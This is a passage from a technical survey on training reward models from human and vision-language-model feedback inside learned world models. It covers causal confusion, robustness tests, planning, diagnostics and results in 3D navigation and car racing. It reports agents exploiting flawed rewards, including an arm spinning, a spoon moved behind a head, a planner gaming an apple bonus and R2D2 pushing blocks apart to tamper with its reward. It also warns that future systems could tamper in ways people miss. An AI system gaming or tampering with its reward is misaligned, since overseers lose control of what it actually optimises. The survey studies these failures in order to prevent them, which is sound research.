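Images offer many such features. Suppose that in every pair of 96-by-72-pixel frames, the one a person prefers contains an apple, which changes 16 pixels by 0.5. By coincidence, the other 6,896 pixels are also brighter by 0.05. A linear reward model trained by gradient descent from zero gives each pixel a weight proportional to this difference, so each pixel contributes in proportion to the difference squared:

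$$\text{apple: } 16 \times 0.5^2 = 4, \qquad \text{brightness: } 6{,}896 \times 0.05^2 \approx 17$$

The model predicts every answer correctly, but about 81 percent of the predicted difference comes from brightness. It would rate a bright, empty room above a dark room with an apple in it. A deep network combines features in more complicated ways, but the labels still don't determine how much it relies on each one. Randomising the colours of the walls and floor, as Rahtz and colleagues did, removes this particular correlation between brightness and apples.

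Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem systematically on simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. The other two main tasks are feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Train an expert agent on the true reward.
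2. Mix different amounts of random action into its behaviour, from none to 100 percent, to get trajectories of varying quality.
3. Compare all pairs among 324 trajectories by their true reward, which gives 52,326 comparisons without mistakes.
4. Train a reward network on them and test it on 1,770 comparisons from 60 separate trajectories.
5. Train a new agent on the learned reward for a million steps, and measure how often it succeeds.

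| Task | Test accuracy of the reward network | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the failing agents higher scores than the successful ones, so poor training of the agents can't explain these failures. The Reacher arm folded up and spun because fast rotation had correlated slightly with reward in the data. In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance. Moving the spoon behind the patient's head therefore scored better than feeding.

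More data helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 percent in feeding, but only from 0 to 1 percent in scratching. Removing features that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved results on Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading feature there was the distance itself, which does affect the true reward.

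Validation accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward model would work. When the simulated user made errors, some models with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5 percent that had trained on less data. This happened because one model could be closer to the true reward than another on the training states but further from it on the states that agents reached. Tien and colleagues showed this on the feeding task with EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions on a chosen set of states. On states from the training trajectories, the model trained on noisy answers was 0.136 from the true reward, and the model trained on perfect answers was 0.165 from it. On states that agents reached while training on the learned reward, the distances were 0.164 and 0.130.

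These networks received lists of positions, angles and forces, not images. A designer can delete joint velocity from a list much more easily than brightness from a photograph. Images can also lack important information. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from the reward network's input, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the network had that information. A camera that can't see into the spoon would create the same problem.

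A person can sometimes correct the confusion by saying why one clip is better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) pairs each comparison with a stated reason and trains the reward model to rank the clips based on that reason rather than on incidental differences between them.

Imagined queries are another possible solution. A search for high predicted reward could produce a clip of the spoon moving behind the head, and a single label would expose the mistake. But this only works if the world model can generate clips in which the two features occur separately. If every recording of CoinRun has the coin on the right, the world model is unlikely to generate clips with the coin anywhere else.

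### Changing the camera, the light and the background

One way to detect reliance on irrelevant features is to change something that shouldn't affect the reward and measure how much the predicted reward changes. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on four reward models for robot arms, including the paper's own, DiTaR. All four learn mainly from videos of robots at work rather than from people's judgements. The table shows how much the predicted reward changed when the same successful behaviour was shown differently.

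| Videos and change | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, camera moved | 24% | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| Simulated, strong change of light | 19% | 39% | 50% | 30% |
| Real, camera moved | 4% | 32% | 10% | 61% |
| Real, strong change of light | 2% | 21% | 30% | 10% |

Even the most stable model's rewards changed by about a fifth or more in simulation. DiTaR is designed to separate the parts of a video that concern the task from the rest. It first trains an encoder that receives the task instruction in words and captures whatever else is needed to reconstruct the video. A second encoder then learns to extract the instruction's information from the video itself, and the reward uses only this second encoder's output. When Li and colleagues replaced this setup with an ordinary reconstruction encoder, the trained robots' average success rate fell from 94 to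 67 percent.

The stability comparison somewhat favors DiTaR. The other three models trained on expert videos of the test tasks, while DiTaR trained mostly on large collections of real robot videos with different machines and camera positions. Some of its stability may come from that variety rather than from the method.

A reward model that always outputs the same number would pass this test, so a team also needs to test changes that should lower the reward. Li and colleagues shuffled nearby frames, which disrupts the action but leaves each frame intact. On simulated videos, DiTaR's reward fell by 22 percent and VIPER's by 10 percent, while the other two models' rewards hardly changed. On real videos, VIPER's reward fell by 10 percent and DiTaR's by 3 percent.

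Tests that vary the camera and the light but not the background don't show how a reward model handles background changes. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes image edits that would test this. The edits alter small areas of the background, add or remove objects away from the robot's gripper, or place a hand or a box partly in front of the scene. None of them changes the correct value for the robot's progress.

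A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, so whether an edit changes that choice matters more than how much it changes the reward on average. If a darker picture lowers the predicted reward of every candidate plan by the same amount, the choice stays the same. A team could therefore apply these edits to the imagined frames of a set of candidate plans and count how often the best plan changes.

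Varied training images should help too. *Rewarding DINO* randomises the position of the camera on the gripper and takes its second view from several cameras. It also estimates its own confidence, because its predictions get worse when something blocks the view.

### Planning step by step

Once the reward model has passed its tests, the agent can use it without any further training through model predictive control. In the 3D arena, it works like this:

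1. The encoder processes all the camera images since the start of the episode and outputs the current latent state.
2. The planner draws 128 action sequences of 100 steps each. Every sequence starts with a random number of turns, all to the left or all to the right, and goes straight ahead for the remaining steps.
3. The next-state network follows each sequence from the current latent state, the decoder produces an image for every step, and the reward network scores the images.
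4. The planner adds any apple bonuses to the predicted rewards $\hat r$ and computes the discounted return of each sequence:

$$\hat R = \sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1}\, \hat r_{t+k}$$

5. The agent carries out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest return.
6. The encoder takes in the new images, and the process starts again.

The discount makes earlier rewards count for more. A bonus of 100 at step 10 adds 91 to the return, but the same bonus at step 100 adds only 37. A plan that keeps a distant apple in view earns 0.25 per step, about 16 in total after discounting, while a plan that triggers the bonus at step 60 gets 55 from the bonus alone.

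The planner samples sequences because the bonus is a fixed rule with thresholds, which has no useful gradient. The way it builds sequences limits the options, so 128 samples can cover many of them. If all turns are the same size, there are only 201 possible sequences (straight ahead, or between 1 and 100 turns to either side), so the planner essentially picks a direction and walks. It can't plan a detour that turns, walks and turns back, although it can take one over several plans.

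The size of the bonus makes this limitation worse. In one version of the arena, red blocks that the agent must not touch lie on the way to the apples. A path that starts with 20 steps beside a block, at −1 each, loses about 18 but can still gain 55 by reaching an apple at step 60. Contractors had been instructed that avoiding the blocks was more important than eating apples, but the bonus can reverse that priority.

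At 60 steps per second, the agent plans 1.7 seconds ahead and acts for 0.8 seconds before it plans again. A full episode of 900 steps requires 18 plans and takes about 15 minutes on 50 machines, or 60 times as long as the episode itself. A real robot would have to plan much faster or stand still while it plans.

In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues instead used a method that plans 50 steps ahead, improves the plan with gradients and carries out only the first action. Planning again after each step lets it correct for a wrong prediction, but takes up to 1,000 searches per episode.

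### From symptom to cause

When the deployed agent behaves badly, the cause may be the world model, the reward model, the bonus or the search. To find out which, Rahtz and colleagues restarted the world model from the point of failure and explored it using a keyboard. They also looked at the plans the agent had rejected. The table lists the main failures they found, with a check for each.

| Symptom | Cause | Check |
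|---|---|---|
| Apples flicker in and out of the predicted images, and the reward fluctuates | The world model doesn't reliably preserve small objects | Play the images beside the reward curve and see whether both change at the same moment |
| The predicted scene dissolves into a jumble of colours | The world model loses coherence over long sequences | Find the step at which this starts and compare it with the length of a plan |
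| The agent stops short of an apple | The reward doesn't rise on approach, or the apple becomes blurred | Restart from the last real frames and walk on by keyboard |
| The agent ignores an apple in plain view | The reward model doesn't respond to it | Find a rejected plan that approaches the apple and plot its rewards |
| The agent has no incentive to eat an apple it has reached | The predicted reward peaks just below 0.7 | Compare the peak with the threshold |
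| The agent turns away from an apple, looks back and repeats | Turning away triggers the bonus | Mark the step where the bonus occurs and look at the images around it |

A restart helps diagnose the third symptom. The tester gives the encoder the real images up to the point where the agent stopped, then walks towards the apple in the imagined arena. If the apple stays sharp but the curve is flat, the reward model is at fault. If the apple dissolves on the way, the reward model may be correctly scoring a bad image.

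The last failure could have occurred even with a perfect reward network, so testing the network on single frames would find no error. The mistake is in the bonus rule. The shape of the plans makes the rule easy to exploit, because an agent that starts a new plan close to an apple can collect the bonus with its first few turns.

Inspecting the reward-maximising clips from the labelling stage wouldn't have reliably revealed the trick either. Rahtz and colleagues made those clips using gradients of the reward network's output alone, but the planner maximised that output and the bonus together. To preview what an agent will do, a team has to search with the complete reward the agent will use, by sampling if necessary.

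### What the rejected plans reveal

Finding out why an agent didn't do something better requires looking at the plans it rejected as well as the one it chose. In one episode, an apple was in view, but the agent turned round and walked the other way. Rahtz and colleagues looked through the other imagined sequences from that moment and found that some went to the apple. Those sequences had scored too low because the reward model hadn't responded to the apple.

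A team can turn this into a routine by saving all 128 sequences with their images and rewards, then working through the following questions for any bad decision:

1. **Did any sequence do the right thing?** If none headed for the apple, the search is at fault and needs more samples or a wider variety of movements.
2. **Did the images show the right result?** If a sequence should have reached the apple but the apple vanished or the scene dissolved, the world model is at fault.
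3. **Did the rewards match the images?** If the apple grew clearly larger while the predicted reward stayed flat, the reward model is at fault.
4. **Did the total favour the right sequence?** If the rewards look sensible at every step but a worse sequence won, the discount, the plan length or the bonus is to blame.

The chosen plan is worth checking in the same way. The team can also compare the predicted images with the real ones for the plan's first 50 steps. The error is probably in the world model if the plan looked safe in the predicted images but led to the edge in reality, and in the reward if the predicted images also showed it going to the edge.

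It is harder to tell whether the world model or the reward model is at fault when the images are only slightly wrong. Half-transparent apples made the predicted reward fluctuate, and they had also made the original labels less consistent. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that poor images caused most of the reward model's mistakes, but they couldn't rule out that people simply find it hard to sketch exact values consistently. Another check is to give the reward network the real image from a moment when its prediction was wrong. If it now predicts the right reward, the world model's image probably caused the error. A wrong prediction is less conclusive, because the network has trained only on imagined images and real ones may differ from them.

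## Results with human labellers in 3D navigation and driving

Agents with these faults could still do much of their task. The 2022 apple study by Rahtz and colleagues and the July 2026 driving study by Kazantzidis and colleagues are the best evidence so far of what the approach achieves with human answers.

### The apple task and its two hazards

The 3D arena has two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by walking up to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds), whichever comes first.

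In one version, the arena has no walls, and a fall over the edge ends the episode. The version with red blocks represents a subtler danger, an agent that interferes with its own reward. The game signals the reward through the distance between two blocks. It places them about a metre apart for a reward of 0 and moves one of them $r$ metres farther away for a reward of $r$. If the agent pushes the block that the game moves, the reward is wrong for one step, until the game puts the block back, but pushing the other block makes the reward wrong for the rest of the episode.

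Each version comes in three sizes. The apples are always the same distance from where the agent starts, but in a larger arena the edges or blocks are further away and easier to avoid.

### What the people did

| Work | People | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena | 20 | 15,000 trajectories | 160 hours |
| Sketching rewards, first round (random movement) | 1 | 500 sketches | 8 hours |
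| Sketching rewards, second round (searched clips) | 1 | 200 sketches | 2 hours |

These appear to be the costs of one world model and one reward model, but the study trained a separate world model for each of the six arenas. The 10 million recorded frames amount to about 46 hours of play, so less than a third of the explorers' paid time produced data. Some contractors reported mild motion sickness because the interface lagged.

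According to the table, a sketch took about 58 seconds in the first round and 36 in the second. The paper also mentions about 90 seconds per sketch, which would bring the total to 17.5 hours, so the labelling may have taken longer than the stated 10 hours.

Labellers were instructed to sketch a zero when a clip was too blurred to read. Blur therefore scores lower than a visible apple, which earns at least 0.25, but higher than a visible hazard, which earns −1. Suppose two plans both lead over the edge, but the predicted video stays sharp for one and blurs before the edge comes close for the other. The sharp plan loses 1 for every frame near the edge, while the blurred plan loses nothing, so the planner would choose the plan with the less predictable outcome.

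Blur could also trigger the apple bonus, because predicted reward drops when an apple blurs away at close range, just as it does when the agent eats one. Rahtz and colleagues did not measure either effect. Giving blur a negative score would have been more cautious, but it might have kept the agent away from apples that the world model renders poorly.

### Two apples out of three

For each arena, the researchers trained three reward models on the same sketches and tested each in five runs of 100 episodes. They compared the results with those of a random agent and of R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true reward.

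In the cliff arenas, the ReQueST agent ate about two of the three apples, and the random agent ate one. R2D2 learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Its penalty for a fall was −1, and when the penalty was raised to −5 or −10, it failed to learn the task.

The apple that the ReQueST agent misses may be the one behind the gate. Under the labelling guide, the agent earns reward for being close to a visible apple but none for stepping on the button, so it has little reason to open the gate.

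Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training R2D2. The falls during ReQueST's training were all mistakes contractors made while recording. Since R2D2 fell at least 900 times, the ratios imply at least 45 contractor falls per arena, or one in about 330 recordings. The researchers say they didn't try very hard to prevent these falls, and they expect that incentives to be careful would bring the number close to zero. The test with accident-free recordings showed that the method doesn't depend on the falls.

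In the arenas with blocks, R2D2 pushed the blocks as far apart as it could. This kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and eating apples no longer affected the reward. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, but it touched the blocks more often than it fell in the cliff arenas, because the blocks are hard to avoid in a small space.

The comparison with blocks favours ReQueST because R2D2's reward depended on the blocks and the game did not penalise touching them. The ReQueST agent's reward came from a network that contractors had trained to output −1 near a block, and the agent couldn't change that network by moving things in the arena. R2D2 might also have avoided the blocks if it had received a penalty through a separate channel.

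The study includes neither a reinforcement learning method designed for safety nor an agent that imitates people. Rahtz and colleagues argue that imitation can't exceed the quality of the demonstrations, whereas a planner with a good reward model can. But eating three apples in this task is easy for a person, so imitation might have matched the ReQueST agent at a lower cost.

With categories instead of sketches, ReQueST barely managed to eat one apple consistently, which is no better than moving at random.

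The agent's performance levelled off at 250 sketches (about 3.6 hours of work), but a team that collected only 250 sketches of random movement might do worse. The researchers drew their smaller sets from both rounds, and the searched clips in those sets came from a reward model that had already trained on all 500 first-round sketches.

### Driving inside the world model

Kazantzidis and colleagues have a person look for informative clips, whereas ReQueST uses a program. Their method is called DROPJ, for dream-world reward learning from one-shot human preferences and justifications. "One-shot" means the person creates all the clips in a single session, before any reward model exists.

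1. Train the world model on recorded drives.
2. A person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys. In Car Racing, this took ten drives of about 30 seconds, or five minutes. The person explores freely and leaves the road on purpose.
3. The program picks random pairs of 20-step segments from these drives.
4. The person says whether the first clip is safe and whether the second is safe. Only if both are safe does the program ask which is better.
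5. Three reward networks train on the answers with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
6. The agent plans with 15 candidate action sequences of 15 steps each, such as driving straight or turning and then driving straight. It carries out four steps of the best one and plans again.

DROPJ reserves the extreme labels, $\mu = 0$ and $\mu = 1$, for choices that safety decides:

| First clip | Second clip | Better clip | Label $\mu$ |
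|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | first, automatically | 1 |
| unsafe | safe | second, automatically | 0 |
| unsafe | unsafe | neither | 0.5 |
| safe | safe | first | 0.75 |
| safe | safe | equal | 0.5 |
| safe | safe | second | 0.25 |

In Obstacle Car Racing, the version with potholes and other cars, the person names the most serious hazard in either clip and then chooses the better clip. Each hazard has a weight between 0.5 and 1, and so does the default reason, which covers everything else, such as driving further. If $w$ is the weight of the named reason, the label is

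$$\mu = \begin{cases} w & \text{if the first clip is better} \\ 0.5 & \text{if they are equal} \\ 1-w & \text{if the second clip is better} \end{cases}$$

For example, let the weights be 1 for potholes, 0.95 for grass and 0.75 for the default reason. In the first clip, the car takes a bend too fast and drives onto the grass. In the second, it takes the bend slowly but stays on the road. The person names grass and chooses the second clip, so $\mu = 1 - 0.95 = 0.05$. If the first car had also hit a pothole, the person would have named the pothole, and the label would have been 0.

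### Do these labels favour safety?

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained in this way prioritise safe behaviour over other goals. The proof uses the slope of the loss, which is the predicted probability minus the label. If the model is undecided and predicts 0.5, the slope has size 0.5 for an answer about safety, which is labelled 1, and 0.25 for an answer about speed, which is labelled 0.75. The answer about safety therefore has twice as strong an effect on the model.

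This holds only for predictions near 0.5. At a prediction of 0.9, the safety answer has a slope of size 0.1, while the speed answer has a slope of size 0.15 in the direction that makes the model less sure of the preferred clip. The stronger pull also doesn't guarantee anything about the finished reward model.

A better argument looks at where training ends. The loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label, which happens when the reward sums of the two clips differ by

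$$\ln \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For a label of 0.75, this reward gap is 1.1. For a label of 1, it is infinite, so the gap keeps growing as long as training continues. The labels limit how much reward the model can assign to speed, but not to safety.

Even so, DROPJ's labels make safety more valuable relative to speed without making it an absolute rule. Suppose the reward is a fixed amount for each new patch of road minus a penalty for each step on the grass. If two safe clips differ by two patches and the label is 0.75, each patch is worth 0.55. Suppose training stops when the penalty for a step on the grass is 1. A plan that cuts a corner, spends two steps on the grass and gains four patches then scores $2.2 - 2 = 0.2$ more than the plan that stays on the road, so the planner would cut the corner. With ordinary labels of 1 for speed as well, the value of a patch could also keep growing, and cutting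 corners could become even more attractive.

Labelling a pair of unsafe clips 0.5 is a weakness. If one clip shows a wheel briefly on the kerb and the other is spent entirely on the grass, this label trains the model to give them the same total reward, which works against a penalty for each step on the grass. When every available plan includes something unsafe, the agent then has less information for choosing the mildest.

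The researchers also tested the idea directly by retraining the reward model with different weights. For every default weight they tried, a higher safety weight led to less driving on the grass, and a safety weight of 1 gave the best results. These results are more convincing than the proof. Valuing speed less also helped, except that lowering the default weight to 0.6 led to a few more steps on the grass, probably because the agent drove worse in general.

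### Results on Car Racing

To separate the effects of its changes, the study tests methods that differ in one respect at a time. The table gives the number of answers each method needed to reach its best model.

| Method | Source of the clips | Kind of answer | Answers | Seconds per answer | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | gradient search | good, unsafe or neutral | 3,675 | 1.7 | 102 min |
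| DROS | person's drives | good, unsafe or neutral | 2,205 | 1.7 | 61 min |
| DROP | person's drives | better clip | 500 | 7.1 | 59 min |
| DROPe | person's drives | better clip or equal | 500 | 7.4 | 62 min |
| DROPJ | person's drives | safety, then better clip | 500 | 7.9 | 66 min |

ReQueST and DROS differ only in who makes the clips. The clips made by a person, in DROS, led to higher returns at every number of labels, but the evidence for a difference in returns between the two best models is weak ($p = 0.06$), and their grass rates did not differ. It is much clearer that DROS saves time, since it needed five minutes of driving and an hour of labelling, while ReQueST took 5.7 hours of searching and labelling.

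DROS and DROP both use a person's drives, but DROP asks for comparisons instead of categories. After the same 20 minutes of labelling, all three comparison methods did considerably better than DROS. Liu and colleagues had criticised ReQueST for making people label every state, and this result supports that criticism, at least for clips as blurry as these.

Asking labellers about safety added half a second per comparison and changed how the car drove. The DROPJ car slowed down before bends, while the other cars often did not, and briefly touched the grass or spun out. DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass than DROP ($p = 0.004$) and DROPe ($p = 0.02$). But it earned a lower return than DROPe ($p = 0.006$), which in some drives almost matched the agent trained on the true reward.

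With DROPJ and the second labeller's answers, the car averaged 2,086 points and never touched the grass. The agent with the true reward averaged about 2,800 points. At 10 points per new patch, that is about 209 patches for the DROPJ car and at least 280 for the agent with the true reward.

There were only two labellers. The first answered the questions for all the methods, and the second repeated all the DROPJ comparisons and some of those for DROP and DROPe. Each test compares ten drives by one selected model per method, so the $p$-values reflect variation between drives, not between people or training runs. The researchers chose each method's best model by its results in the real game, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in a new project.

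Mistaken answers about unsafe clips do the most harm, so the researchers tested a way to catch them. An ensemble of reward models, trained on answers known to be correct, predicts each new answer. If the prediction is far from the person's answer, or the models' predictions conflict, the program prompts the person to check. In a preliminary test with falsified answers, the method easily caught obvious errors.

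When the researchers changed the game after training, the car could still drive the track in reverse or on a wider road. On a narrower road, the DROPe car couldn't stay on the track unless the researchers adjusted the planner. The DROPJ car tried to stay on the road even where it barely fitted, and sometimes stopped in very sharp bends. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the car drive much worse. The reward model had probably learned to reward grey and penalise green, and comparisons on tracks with the same colours couldn't correct that.

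### Potholes and other cars

The labeller needed more time when there were more hazards. The researchers used 60 drives inside the world model instead of 10, each 30 seconds long. With potholes alone, they collected 1,000 comparisons at 8.7 seconds each, or about 2.4 hours in total. With potholes and cars, they collected 1,500 at 9.1 seconds each, or about 3.8 hours. Part of the increase made up for more clips that the labeller had to skip because of artefacts.

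With potholes alone, weighting both hazards at 1 and the default reason at 0.75 was safer than weighting everything at 1. It also improved the return, because the car got stuck in potholes less often. When only the pothole weight was lowered to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering only the grass weight made the car hit fewer potholes but leave the road more often, because it drove onto the grass to keep its distance from them.

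Once the game included other cars, the lower default weight reduced collisions with cars but increased contact with grass and potholes, so it no longer helped overall. This counts against the theorem's general claim, since the weights met its conditions. The researchers suggest that the car had also been learning to avoid danger from preferences between two safe clips, because the labeller marked down clips in which the car was heading towards an obstacle without reaching it. The lower default weight made these preferences count for less too.

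Small changes to the hazard weights still had visible effects. With every other weight at 1, a grass weight of 0.98 produced a car that hit no other cars and very few potholes but drove on the grass more. The formula for the reward gap may explain this, because the best-fitting gap is 3.9 at a weight of 0.98 but has no limit at 1. However, the weights could not control each hazard separately. Lowering the weight for cars to 0.98 also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

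### Who finds the informative cases

| | 3D arena (2022) | Car Racing (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | 15,000 | 600 |
| Source of the clips | random actions, then gradient search | five minutes of driving by a person |
| Answers | 700 sketches | 500 comparisons |
| Labelling time | 10 hours | 66 minutes |
| Result | 2 of 3 apples | 2,086 points (second labeller) |
| Result with the true reward | 3 of 3 apples | about 2,800 points |

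Car Racing is a much simpler task, so the table doesn't show that DROPJ is ten times as efficient. If the recorded drives were as long as the imagined ones, recording 600 of them took about five hours, so in both studies recording took longer than labelling.

The two teams also count accidents differently. Rahtz and colleagues include every fall by a contractor. Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states in training, but they don't count the deliberate mistakes in their recordings. A team without records of past accidents would have to include its own deliberate mistakes in the count.

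With DROPJ, a person who knows the task can quickly produce the important cases, such as a skid in a bend. But they make all the clips before the reward model exists, so they can't respond to its mistakes. In the 3D arena, the second round of sketches could correct a model that overrated some behaviour.

The lack of a second round may have done little harm in Car Racing because the planner was weak. If 1 percent of action sequences have a wrongly inflated reward, the Car Racing planner, which compares 15 independent sequences, has a 14 percent chance of finding at least one. The 3D agent compares 128, which raises the chance to 72 percent. A project with a stronger planner has more reason to follow the person's drives with a round of automatic search.

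The two studies also treat unreadable clips differently. DROPJ's labellers could skip them, so the reward model was never trained to score blur as neutral. It still has to score blurred predictions during planning, and its output for them could be anything.

### What both studies assume

Both methods need people who can record enough of the environment without serious accidents. Twenty contractors could share the work in the arena because anyone can walk around it. For a task such as flying a helicopter, a few experts would have to make all the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on other data might need fewer recordings.

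Both also assume that a person recognises danger when it appears on screen. The researchers decided beforehand what was dangerous. The contractors' instructions named the edge and the red blocks, and the labelling screen in Obstacle Car Racing had buttons for grass, potholes and cars. The experiments therefore test whether people can spot hazards they know about. Rahtz and colleagues consider this enough for tasks of current practical interest, but they warn that future systems may find ways of tampering with their rewards that people can't recognise. A labeller would approve an imagined clip of such tampering because it would look harmless.

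Both methods need imagined outcomes that match reality, which the shortcut through the wall in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' maze example does not. The apple arena and the racing game are both simulated, so tests can be repeated without risk. Neither study used a physical robot, and both list robot experiments as a next step.

### Judging imagined video of robots

The closest robot study is *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Its world model is a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters, further trained on 95,599 recordings of a robot arm, about 19,000 of them failures. It predicts the views of three cameras, including one on the arm's wrist that shows whether the gripper has made contact with an object.

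The researchers wanted to improve an existing policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They ran this policy inside the world model and varied the wording of the instruction or the arm's starting position to get different behaviour. For each task, they generated 400 imagined trajectories, and people judged which were successful. The researchers kept 25 to 50 trajectories and trained the policy to imitate them. Its success rate with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7 to 83.4 percent.

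This confirms that human judgements of imagined robot video can be useful, but Guo and colleagues did not fit a reward model to them. They discarded the failures, which would have made up most of a reward model's training data. They also doubt their world model is accurate enough to improve how the policy physically carries out instructions it already follows. The world model simulated collisions and sliding objects poorly, and it tended to underestimate how often the policy succeeded.

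Other robot studies use people's judgements to test policies. *No Free Checker*, a 2026 survey of ways to verify robot policies, uses the term "outcome preservation" for the main requirement, that an imagined trajectory must end in the same success or failure as the real one would. It also describes a vision-language model trained to reproduce people's ratings of imagined video. The model is close to a reward model, but it is meant to rate more video than people could watch, and no robot plans with it.

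In *ViTacWorld* (2026), one person scored 600 real robot trials and an imagined version of each by the same criteria. Across the 12 combinations of policy and task, the real and imagined success rates had a correlation of 0.86 but differed by 12 percentage points on average. The imagined trials are accurate enough to tell a good policy from a bad one, but not to rank two similar policies.

Imagined video that shows success where the real action failed is more harmful to a reward model than the opposite error in Guo and colleagues' work. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared people's judgements of imagined video with the true outcomes of the same actions in a simulator. The older world models often showed a successful grasp where the real one had failed. According to the line fitted to their results, a policy that really succeeds 10 percent of the time appears to succeed 18 percent of the time. At least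 44 percent of the apparent successes would then be false, and a reward model trained on them would learn to reward failed grasps. The new world model in *DreamTrue* reduced the average error in success rates from 13 to 7 percentage points and almost eliminated the bias towards success.

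## Vision-language models as labellers and reward models

In the studies of the previous section, people had to watch the clips, which limits how many clips a team can use. A vision-language model can do some of this work if someone describes the goal in a sentence. It can compare pairs of images to provide labels for training a small reward network, or it can score the agent's observations directly.

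### Fitting a reward network to a model's comparisons

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, trained simulated agents on comparisons from models such as GPT-4V and Gemini. The method works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores an image of every step.
2. The program draws two stored images at random.
3. The vision-language model describes both images and compares how well each achieves the goal.
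4. A second prompt repeats this description and asks for a label: first image better, second image better or no difference.
5. The program discards pairs labelled "no difference" and fits the reward network to the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss.
6. It recomputes the reward of all stored experience, and the agent continues training.

The researchers used one prompt template for seven tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth, and changed only the goal sentence. They had the model compare pairs of images because a model's numerical scores tend to be noisy and inconsistent. They report better results with comparisons than when the same model rated single images between 0 and 1. But each comparison covers two still images, so the reward network can't learn about events that no single frame shows, such as an apple being eaten.

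*VLM-AR3L* adds a second network that compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. Let $p^+$ be the predicted probability that the current image is closer to the goal, and $p^-$ the network's prediction for the earlier image when the two inputs are swapped. The relative reward is

$$r^{\text{rel}}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p^+ > 0.52 \text{ and } p^- < 0.48 \\ -1 & \text{if } p^- > 0.52 \text{ and } p^+ < 0.48 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

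If $p^+$ is 0.60 and $p^-$ is 0.30, the agent gets a reward of 1. If they are 0.60 and 0.55, the network favours whichever image comes first, and the agent gets no reward. The agent trains on the average of this relative reward and an ordinary reward for the current image.

The relative reward helps with cyclic tasks. In one test, the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring. No position on the ring is better than any other, so a reward for single images failed, while the relative reward worked. But in a task that isn't cyclic, an agent could also earn relative reward forever by repeating a loop, if the network wrongly scores every part of the loop as progress.

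With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the labeller, both methods reached 100 percent success on six control and robot tasks. The agents there received the simulator's state and only the reward came from images. For the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers also started the gripper near the object and centred the camera on it. The methods differed on four tasks in the video game Minecraft, where the agent received only images:

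| Task | Hand-written reward | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 99% | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 38% | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 58% | 29% | 52% |

These averages come from three training runs, with five test episodes at each run's best point, so they are optimistic and imprecise. The standard errors for RL-VLM-F are between 22 and 38 percentage points.

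The study also measured the accuracy of the labels on 100 image pairs per task. With the prompt used in training, Gemini was right on 58 to 91 percent of the pairs, depending on the task. Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, did little better than guessing. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy from 58 to 70 percent on carrying a glass of water but lowered it from 82 to 62 percent on fighting the spider. A team therefore needs some pairs with known answers to choose a prompt.

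### Fitting labels that are often wrong

Small open models cost less to run but make more mistakes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* used models with 8 and 16 billion parameters on seven simulated robot tasks. Their accuracy ranged from 48 to 75 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for always choosing the same image.

One possible remedy is to replace the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P$, with the mean absolute error, $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward network gives to the labelled answer. If the network gives a label only a 5 percent chance, cross-entropy has a slope of 0.95 with respect to the reward gap, but the absolute error has a slope of only $0.05 \times 0.95$, or about 0.05. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore has little effect under the absolute error, which is useful if the label is probably wrong.

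The study compared the two losses on four tasks and found no improvement, so it kept cross-entropy. This result is plausible even if the labelling mistakes are random. If a random quarter of the labels for a pair are wrong, the best-fitting reward gap is 1.1, the same as with DROPJ's label of 0.75. This gap is smaller than it would be with correct labels, but the better image still gets the higher reward.

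The mistakes were also systematic. On four of the tasks, the labelling model chose the second image in 81 to 94 percent of its answers, although the test included every pair in both orders. For this kind of error, asking about each pair in both orders helps more than changing the loss. Suppose a model answers "second" without regard to the images 80 percent of the time and answers correctly otherwise. It is always right when the better image comes second, but only 20 percent of the time when the better image comes first, so it is right on 60 percent of all questions. If the program keeps only the pairs for which the model picks the same image in both orders, it keeps a fifth of them, and all of those labels are correct.

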